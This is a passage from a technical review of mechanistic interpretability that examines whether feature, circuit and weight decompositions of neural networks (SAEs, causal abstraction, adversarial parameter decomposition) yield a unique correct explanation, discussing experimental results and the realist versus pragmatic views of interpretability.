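If a feature is the network's variable for tense, one might expect steering it not to change sentiment. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with several kinds of SAE. They used artificial English sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area.

The features looked well separated if judged only by when they were active. Most responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and at least ten features were needed to detect a concept about as well as possible. For steering, the researchers chose the feature with the highest gradient attribution for each concept, because earlier work had found that the best features for detecting a concept are often not the best for controlling it. They set each chosen feature to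 five times its maximum and used classifiers on the final layer to measure the change in every concept.

Steering increased the intended concept but also changed unrelated ones. The selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the unrelated ones. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 across models and SAEs, though a few features scored as high as 2.74. Because the denominator adds up several changes, the score can be below 1 even when the intended concept changes most. Still, the side effects were large, and the activity-based measures had not indicated them.

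When the researchers steered two features at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of at least 0.93, and usually 1.00. The features therefore pass an additivity test but fail the selectivity test. Mueller and colleagues take the additivity to mean that the features act on separate subspaces. It may instead mean that the path from the steered layer to the classifiers is close to linear for these changes. Mixed directions would then pass the additivity test too, as the rotated axes do in the linear network.

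A feature with poor selectivity may still be the network's own variable. A network may use one variable to compute several others, so changing its tense variable could also affect a classifier for voice. Steering at five times the maximum also takes the network far from its usual activations.

### Editing with random directions

A causal test is more convincing if random features fail it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, keeping part of the dictionary frozen at random values.

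Their causal test was RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether one fact about something can be changed without changing the others. For instance, transferring some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. A trained mask selects which features to transfer. The score is the average of two rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the rest.

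| What the researchers kept random | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (an ordinary SAE) | about 0.72 |
| Decoder directions, with limited movement | 0.73 |
| Encoder directions | 0.63 |
| Decoder directions, completely fixed | 0.57–0.62 |

With 320 active features, the SAE with limited movement scored 0.78, higher than the ordinary SAE. But its directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, enough for learned components to make up 36% of a direction's squared length. The completely fixed directions are a cleaner baseline, and they scored noticeably worse than trained ones. Training helps, but a dictionary can achieve most of the score with directions unrelated to the network.

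The mask probably explains much of this. It can select a useful combination from tens of thousands of features even if none of them is meaningful alone. A good RAVEL score is then evidence about the combination, not the individual features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, where the gap between trained and random features may differ.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

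The tests so far concern single features. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether requiring a complete explanation, with every step included, leaves only one candidate. They trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to list and count the possible explanations.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations and with the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

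The second strategy starts with an algorithm, such as a particular sequence of logic gates, and looks for its variables in the network. An alignment assigns a group of neurons to each variable. To test an alignment, a researcher runs the network on one input but gives those neurons the activations they have on a second input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the swaps tested. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

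As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

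These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because two circuits that differ by a single connection can count separately. XOR also has only four distinct inputs (plus small amounts of noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. Even so, two different algorithms passed every swap on the same network. They are conflicting accounts of what the network computes, and preferring the simplest explanation did not resolve the conflict.

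Language models can also have very different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuit-like subgraphs that each complete the sentences about Mary and John perfectly. Of the parts that belong to either subgraph, only 4.1% belong to both.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to groups of neurons, but a network may store a variable along a direction or in some more complicated way. Researchers allow for this with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts h to new coordinates. They replace some entries of φ(h) with the corresponding entries from another input and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In DAS, φ is a rotation or reflection.

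Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if φ can be any invertible function at each layer. They prove that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
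3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, φ can work as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, φ can compute every variable in the algorithm and put each one in separate entries of its output. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new combination to an activation that produces the algorithm's output for that combination. The second condition holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to meet it in practice.

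Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem also relies on the freedom to use any invertible function. Here the result is still not unique, even though the researcher knows the whole network and can intervene on it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes a related ambiguity, in which an algorithm that is an exact abstraction of one model is also an abstraction of any model produced from that model by an invertible change of variables.

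In practice, a researcher also has to learn φ from examples. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network for φ and tested it on Pythia models with the Mary and John task. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one of them. The learned maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a smaller network with random weights, learned maps reached over 80% on a task that compares two equalities.

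The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. For one algorithm, which copies the first input before doing anything else, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map tested. The suspected reason is that the flexible map was still too small.

### Neuron groups in pretrained models

One can enumerate every subset of a small group of neurons, although enumerating every circuit in a language model is impossible. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each. The groups were selected partly using gradient attribution and single-neuron interventions.

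The questions had two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the correct answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from a question that asks only for the main character into the model's run on the two-step question. If the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar", the patch had changed its answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
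|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that was enough | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that were each enough | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed the answer, so the selected 12 clearly mattered. But the full group was rarely necessary, and on more than half of the questions, two separate parts of it could each change the answer alone. Other neurons outside the 12 may also be able to change it.

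This is a milder kind of non-uniqueness than in the XOR network. The neurons' effects were close to additive, so when the model's initial preference for the right answer is small, many different small subsets can change its answer. These subsets may still all be parts of one mechanism. Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets on 13 of 15 questions where the initial preference was below 4 logits, but on only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

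A separate experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual causal checks without carrying the relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects were additive, with an R² of 0.99, and carried over to new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on this constant signal, which contained no detectable information about any particular capital.

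### Which restrictions leave fewer explanations?

Restricting φ to linear maps rules out many of the alignments that Sutter and colleagues found. On the Mary and John task, flexible maps reached nearly 100% accuracy throughout the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. On the equality task, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, while flexible maps fitted every layer.

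Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store variables linearly, and the interventions do not test that assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates a variable. The risk grows with more expressive maps, one of which made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

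Testing on unseen inputs is a useful restriction because it does not require choosing a kind of map in advance. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible map was perfectly accurate on new sentences with familiar names, but had low accuracy on names it had not been trained on. Such a test would expose many lookup tables, but it would not distinguish between explanations that generalise equally well, such as the two algorithms that fit the XOR network on all its inputs.

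Training a network on more tasks can also reduce the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly after that. They suggest that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity, which gives some reason to hope that language models have fewer alternative explanations than toy networks of the same size would. But a researcher studying an existing model cannot use this as a test.

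Further interventions can rule out specific claims. Resampling the capital neurons reduced their effect from 27% to about zero, which rules out that they store the capital being asked about. In the two-step questions, patching reduced the model's preference by 152–189% on the question for which Yavuz had selected the neurons, but by 9–18% on other questions, so the neurons do not form a general mechanism for intermediate answers. Neither result identifies a unique decomposition of the activations.

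Distinguishing "blue square" from blue and square would require interventions that create activations no input produces. A researcher could insert blue without any shape, and network A's "blue" neuron would respond as usual, which would not be expected if the network used the combined features. But the toy network that copies x shows that an unusual activation can turn on a pathway that is normally inactive, so the interventions that could best distinguish the candidates are also the hardest to interpret.

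Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found signs of this problem in how researchers compare circuits. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how close the output stays to the original model's. The team compared pairs of circuits of equal size for four language-model tasks and checked which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. For circuits found by four automated search methods, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

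The score's reliability depended heavily on the type of replacement. Another experiment compared pairs of circuits made by swapping components in and out of a known circuit for comparing years. The score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors, which suggests that the altered surroundings caused many of them. The check on new prompts also used replacements from other prompts, so it doesn't directly measure the true mechanism. Using several kinds of replacement would at least show which conclusions depend on that choice. Some methods for decomposing weights go further and search for the ablations that do the most damage.

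## Does decomposing the weights give a more definite answer?

An SAE or transcoder is a separate model that imitates part of a network, so its features need not correspond to anything in the network's weights. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed on any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

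The parts of a weight decomposition must add up to the weights. Activation methods have no comparable constraint, but many different decompositions satisfy this one. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of a part that copies the component along (0.71, 0.71) and a part that copies the component along (0.71, −0.71), and every other rotation gives another valid pair. A more definite answer has to come from requiring that few parts be necessary and from a rule about what counts as a single part.

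### From attributions to random ablations

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They wanted the shortest description of what a network does on each input, so they set three requirements. The parts must sum to the network's weights, the output on any input should be reproducible with as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. On each input, the method estimates every part's attribution from gradients, keeps the k parts with the highest attributions, and runs the network with only those parts. Training penalises any difference from the original output.

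They tested the method on a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each column of the network's weight matrix handles one feature, so the columns are the obvious parts to look for. The method found their directions almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, but made them about 11% too short. It also worked only with carefully chosen settings, especially k, and each part took up as much memory as the whole network.

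*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced these large parts with rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent UVᵀ is built from two vectors, U and V. It computes the dot product of V with the activation x and adds that multiple of U to the layer's output.

They also replaced the fixed k with a learned score for each subcomponent on each input, its causal importance g. A score of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means a researcher can remove any fraction of it without changing the output. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises changes in the output. A further penalty pushes g towards zero, so g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

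On the same toy network, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the lengths were almost exactly right. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a layer that copies its two inputs unchanged. A transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into narrower features as its dictionary grew. The stochastic method used only two subcomponents for the copying layer and five for the toy network's features, although many more were available. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

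The two methods gave different results on another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the matrix that carries the neurons' output, the attribution-based method found about 100 parts, while the stochastic method found a single block of rank 50 that acts as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think the second result is right and attribute the first to a poor choice of k. But they had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so there was no independently known answer for that matrix to check the methods against. In versions with two or three layers, the results also depended on the seed.

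### The adversarial method

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the approach to a language model in April 2026. Their adversarial parameter decomposition works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, Δ. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
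2. Use a second transformer, which sees the original network's activations, to predict g for every subcomponent at every token. The remainder always has g = 0.
3. Choose a number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiply the subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r. If g = 1, it stays intact whatever r is. If g = 0.6, between 60% and 100% of it stays.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
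5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions of g to reduce the total of five loss terms.

| Loss term | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | The output stays the same when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The output stays the same when an optimiser chooses r to do as much damage as possible |
| Importance minimality | Few subcomponents are necessary at each token |
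| Frequency minimality | No subcomponent is necessary on more tokens than it has to be |
| Remainder penalty | Δ is small, so the subcomponents nearly sum to the weights on their own |

The adversarial term targets the most harmful combinations of ablations, which random ablations seldom hit. In an otherwise identical run without it, the decomposition performed much worse when most of the supposedly unnecessary weights were removed.

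The frequency term discourages a kind of merging that the rank-one rule allows. If two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum is still a rank-one matrix, so one subcomponent can hold both. Importance minimality doesn't discourage this, because one or the other mechanism is necessary whenever the combined subcomponent is. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent that is necessary on s tokens is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is about 4,480 for one subcomponent that is necessary on 500 tokens and about 3,990 in total for two that are necessary on 250 each, so training favours the split.

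### Why splitting should fail

A penalty that favours narrow parts could easily bring back feature splitting. The ablation rule is supposed to prevent this. Suppose a layer just copies a number, so that its true part has a weight of 1. A spurious decomposition could have one part for English text and one for French, each with a weight of 1, so that either can do the whole job. A correction part with a weight of −1 keeps the sum right. On English text, only the English part would count as necessary. If the input is 1, the output depends on what else remains:

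| Parts that remain on English text | Output |
|---|---|
| English | 1 |
| English, French and correction | 1 |
| English and French | 2 |
| English and correction | 0 |

The decomposition passes if the researcher removes all the unnecessary parts together but fails if they remove just one. Giving the English and French parts a weight of 0.5 each makes the correction unnecessary, but then both parts are necessary on every text, which is worse than having one. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out an extreme case, a lookup table with an invented part for every training input.

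The rule also helps with the coloured shapes. Suppose each object's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, with all the directions at right angles. Splitting the weights of network A's next layer by neuron gives four parts: blue, red, square and circle. Only the blue and square parts are necessary for a blue square, because the red and circle parts read zero and removing them has no effect.

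A decomposition with one part per object would need only one part at a time. But a "blue square" part would have to read zero on the other three objects, so that it makes no difference whether it is present. A subcomponent's reading is linear, and in terms of activations,

blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle.

The part would therefore read 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 on blue squares as well, and would never do anything. (A ReLU could hide a negative reading, but another part would then have to cancel it to keep the sum right, and removing only one of the two would change the output.)

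Now suppose network B's "blue square" neuron computes ReLU(blue + square − 1), and its other three neurons do the same for their objects. Splitting by neuron gives one part per object, and this time the split passes the ablation test. On a blue circle, removing the "blue square" part changes that neuron's input from 0 to −1, and ReLU turns both into 0. Separate colour and shape parts also pass the test, but each object needs two. Minimality therefore selects separate parts for A and combined parts for B. In this idealised case, using the weights recovers the distinction that ordinary and end-to-end SAEs miss.

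### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of the same 67-million-parameter model they used for end-to-end transcoders. These matrices hold about 28 million of its parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were necessary at each token.

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy |
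|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 |

Together, the subcomponents almost reproduce the model, but the small set of necessary ones is much less accurate. The original model had already reached a cross-entropy of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

For the MLPs, the decomposition harmed the model's performance less than transcoders did at the same level of sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. This comparison favoured the decomposition, because its training used the model's final output while the transcoders' training used each MLP's output. When the transcoders also learned from the final output, the advantage disappeared. In one setting, they raised the cross-entropy by 0.23, and the decomposition raised it by 0.42. But these transcoders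 did well only in the input mode (clean or error-propagating) they had trained in, while the decomposition's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every mode. This suggests that the decomposition relies less than these transcoders on compensating for errors elsewhere.

The method also found parts that do not match the model's division into attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both with weights spread over several heads, together direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most other query subcomponents changed average attention very little.

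### The same number of parts, but not the same parts

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents. The number in use, meaning active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence that the decomposition does not produce ever narrower parts just because more subcomponents are available.

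They also measured how many parts of a smaller decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions as a match. When they compared per-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, 57% of features had more than one match. Between the smallest and largest weight decompositions, only 2.7% of subcomponents did. But a low figure can also mean that many subcomponents have no match at all, and the comparison across seeds suggests that this is likely.

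For that comparison, they ran the decomposition with five seeds and measured the average similarity between each part and its closest counterpart in another run.

| What they compared | After training | Random starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Output directions (U) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input directions (V) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents (UVᵀ) | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The similarity for whole subcomponents is lower partly because it is the product of the similarities of the two directions. If both are 0.7, the whole subcomponent scores 0.49. The single directions are a fairer comparison with transcoder features. Their similarity was slightly higher than that of features from per-layer transcoders trained on the final output (0.44), but much lower than that of features from transcoders trained on each MLP's output (0.81).

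With an average of about 0.5, a group of subcomponents could still be stable while many others are not, but this average is hard to reconcile with a method that reliably finds one answer. The runs may have stopped at different imperfect solutions, or the five loss terms may allow many equally good ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the second possibility, that there may be a whole space of optimal decompositions that are all faithful to the network. They call parts that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

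### What the researcher still chooses

Some of the freedom comes from parts that always work together. If both parts of the copying matrix are necessary on every input, rotating them changes none of the five loss terms. If some inputs use only the first number and others only the second, the original pair has a lower loss, because both rotated parts are necessary on every input. The rank-50 block in the toy network has this freedom, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that its subcomponents need not line up with any particular axes. They consider this harmless because the subcomponents belong to one larger component. On that view, the method identifies the block but not any variables inside it.

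This could be a serious limitation in practice. A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing the language-model results worried that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens. A co-author replied that the method can find such circuits, as it did for attention to recent tokens. But it would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token or always used them together.

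Researchers also have to choose how to define simplicity. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that measuring it by rank favours mechanisms within a single layer, because the same computation can have a higher rank when spread over several layers. In the language-model work, the researchers arrived at the frequency penalty largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best. They also have to tune the coefficient on importance minimality, because setting it too high ruins the reconstruction and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active.

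In the 2025 toy experiments, setting the weight too high split the rank-50 block into roughly one part per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importance values. So when a result changes with a setting, that does not always mean the underlying question has several answers.

The decomposition also depends on the data, because a part can be unnecessary on one set of inputs and essential on another. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to save computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs.

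It is also unclear how strictly to enforce the ablation rule. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add noise of 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. The total is typically about 0.3, but an adversary can raise it to about 5 by removing the circuits with negative noise. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to call all these circuits necessary, so in testing they make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts. Even then, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts therefore matter a great deal. This weakens the argument against spurious parts, which assumes that no such combination exists.

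The last choice is how to group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. The proposed method minimises a description length in which each use of a component costs

log₂(k) + α × rank,

where k is the number of components and α is a setting chosen by the researcher. Suppose two subcomponents are equally common and k is 10,000. With α = 1, it pays to merge them if the second is necessary on more than about 13% of the tokens where the first is. With α = 10, the threshold is about 60%. The same subcomponents can therefore form different components. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and rarely used the grouping because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. It also considers only subcomponents that are necessary at the same token, so it can miss a query and a key that work together from different positions.

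### Larger models

The method may also need more help in larger networks. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They showed a language model five texts, four on which one subcomponent was active and one on which another was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
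|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The adversarial method may do better with other settings or when it decomposes a whole model. Its low scores also don't show that the parts it finds are wrong, since a real mechanism could be hard to describe. But its success on the small model doesn't guarantee success on other models.

Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that activations can narrow the choice. Their method learns one sparse code that both reconstructs the model's activations, as an SAE does, and switches parts of the weight matrix on and off. Removing selected parts from the Qwen matrix affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts, while the adversarial method did no better than random. However, their training loss does not require the parts to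 sum to the original weights or to survive ablation in any combination, the two constraints that rule out spurious parts in the toy examples. The method also relies again on a sparse description of activations, which is biased towards combined features.

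## Must there be one correct decomposition?

Five runs of the same weight decomposition produced parts that matched only loosely. Researchers could respond by looking for a better method or by accepting that several decompositions may be right. They disagree about which response is right partly because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, they have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

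### The realist case

Realists think a network has its own features, whether or not anyone finds them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of how a network gets from input to output through the structures it has learned. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones.

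Their main argument comes from the philosophy of science. If a theory keeps predicting new observations correctly, its success would be a miracle unless the theory were roughly true. They apply this twice:

1. Networks make good predictions on data they have never seen. This would be miraculous if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world, so there are real features to find.
2. If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations also behave as representations should under interventions, it would be miraculous if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

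This is a decent argument that there is something to find, but a weaker argument that there is only one thing to find. The first step is about structure in the world, which is closer to data-generating factors than to internal variables. In the second step, the success of one explanation is not evidence against another that does equally well. For example, the separate and combined dictionaries for the four coloured shapes are both exact, so both are perfectly faithful by this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but they also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it.

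Bushnaq and colleagues have a more practical reason for hoping to find the network's own parts. They think their weight decomposition method assumes less about the form of the computation, because its parts stay within the network's original architecture, while a transcoder imposes a new one. The method still needs a definition of simplicity, which the architecture does not supply.

Song and colleagues argue that good methods should converge, whatever one thinks about ur-explanations. If every run gives a new dictionary, researchers must reinterpret thousands of features each time and can't build on circuits that others found. In their experiments with a small language model, features that matched more closely across runs also had more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged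 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

However, one of their experiments with artificial data shows that runs can disagree even when each has recovered the true features. They gave SAEs 160 features to learn 80 true ones. The true features matched features in the learned dictionaries with an average similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAEs had more features than they needed, each run could represent the same true feature in several acceptable ways. Poor agreement between dictionaries trained on real networks is therefore compatible with realism, but it leaves realists with no way to tell which features are the true ones.

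### Decompositions as tools

Paulo and Belrose draw a different conclusion from the disagreement between seeds. They regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, and don't expect them to form a complete or universal list. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which reflects a similar view. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition".

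*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends this view on philosophical grounds. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true level. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a mechanism made of ion channels that open and close in another. Feature splitting counts as a failure only if we assume that a network has one correct level of detail. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

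A general base64 feature and the separate features for letters and digits that it splits into can both be accurate descriptions, just as an account of the heart can be true alongside an account of its cells. This comparison works less well for rival descriptions at the same level. The two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues fitted to one XOR network contradict each other about which steps the network takes. Either algorithm is enough to predict the network's answers, but explaining how the network gets them requires resolving that contradiction, and accepting descriptions at several levels doesn't resolve it.

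In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take a position in between by treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If units at one level are unstable, they see that as a reason to look for stable units at another level. For example, if individual features change from seed to seed but the subspaces they occupy do not, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for some features, the subspace may be the better unit.

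### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, try to make such disagreements more precise by asking researchers to name the quantity they want to know, the interventions they can use to find it, and the equivalence class that remains afterwards. For example, someone who claims that a direction v in a language model's activations is "the network's honesty feature" would need to name all three.

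The claim could mean three things. The first is that activity along v predicts honest answers, which is a correlation. The second is that adding v makes answers more honest, which is a claim about an intervention. The third is that a particular dishonest answer would have been honest if the activity along v had been higher, which is a counterfactual that we can evaluate only after specifying what else stays fixed. Steering experiments address the second meaning, so the quantity to measure is the change in an honesty score when we add v at one layer, on a chosen set of prompts.

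Suppose the honesty score is 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two entries of the activation. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 2) raises the score by 2. The equivalence class consists of every direction (v₁, v₂) with 2v₁ + v₂ = 2, so calling any one of them "the honesty feature" is not yet justified.

More measurements can shrink the class. If h₂ also makes answers more cautious, we can measure caution too and reject every direction that changes it, which leaves only (1, 0). But this assumes that the network has separate variables for honesty and caution. If it has one variable for both, the test rejects the right direction. And if the activation has a third entry that affects neither score, (1, 0, v₃) passes for every value of v₃.

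This leaves a more modest claim, that adding v at this layer makes answers to prompts like these more honest, as would adding any other direction in the class. To get closer to the original claim, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that v works on new kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines as expected with the network's other computations.

The training data can limit the answer in the same way. If honest answers in the data are always cautious, a method that learns from differences between examples cannot separate honesty from caution. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two pieces of iron, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and that nobody can tell apart without a magnet.

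They also classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", so part of this gap may reflect how researchers in the field usually phrase claims.

A well-chosen intervention can help rule out competing explanations of how a system works, as well as show that a part matters. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were about to move, when neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area are active. After researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered. After they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, these results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Showing only that each hemisphere affects movement would have left several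 explanations open.

This position is compatible with realism, since one member of the equivalence class may be the true answer. It also gives pragmatists a reason to care about identifiability, because success on one task is good evidence of success on another only if the first task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail the second.

### Explanations as fitted models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the same idea in statistical terms. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They deliberately did not correct for making thousands of comparisons, so a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise find explanations in networks with random weights.

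The proposal is to treat an explanation as a simple model fitted to the network. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The score of an explanation e is

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer, e's answer),

taken over the questions. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest score, up to harmless changes. Otherwise the researcher should report the whole set of winners.

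We can apply this to the coloured shapes. The permitted explanations are the separate dictionary and the combined one, and each question is how the next layer responds to some activation. One set of questions uses the four familiar objects, and another inserts blue without any shape. The combined features can only approximate blue alone, and their closest approximation is two-thirds of blue plus a third each of square and circle. The table shows the squared error in the next layer's neurons.

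| Question | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, either network | 0 | 0 |
| Blue alone, network A | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue alone, network B | 0 | 0 |

The two dictionaries tie on the first set of questions. When we add the second set, the separate features do better for network A, whose own variables are blue and square, but the dictionaries still tie for network B. No question about a mixture of colours and shapes could give evidence against the separate features, because they can reproduce any such mixture exactly. We prefer combined features for network B because they explain its next layer more simply, and that preference must come from the researcher's choice of which explanations to permit.

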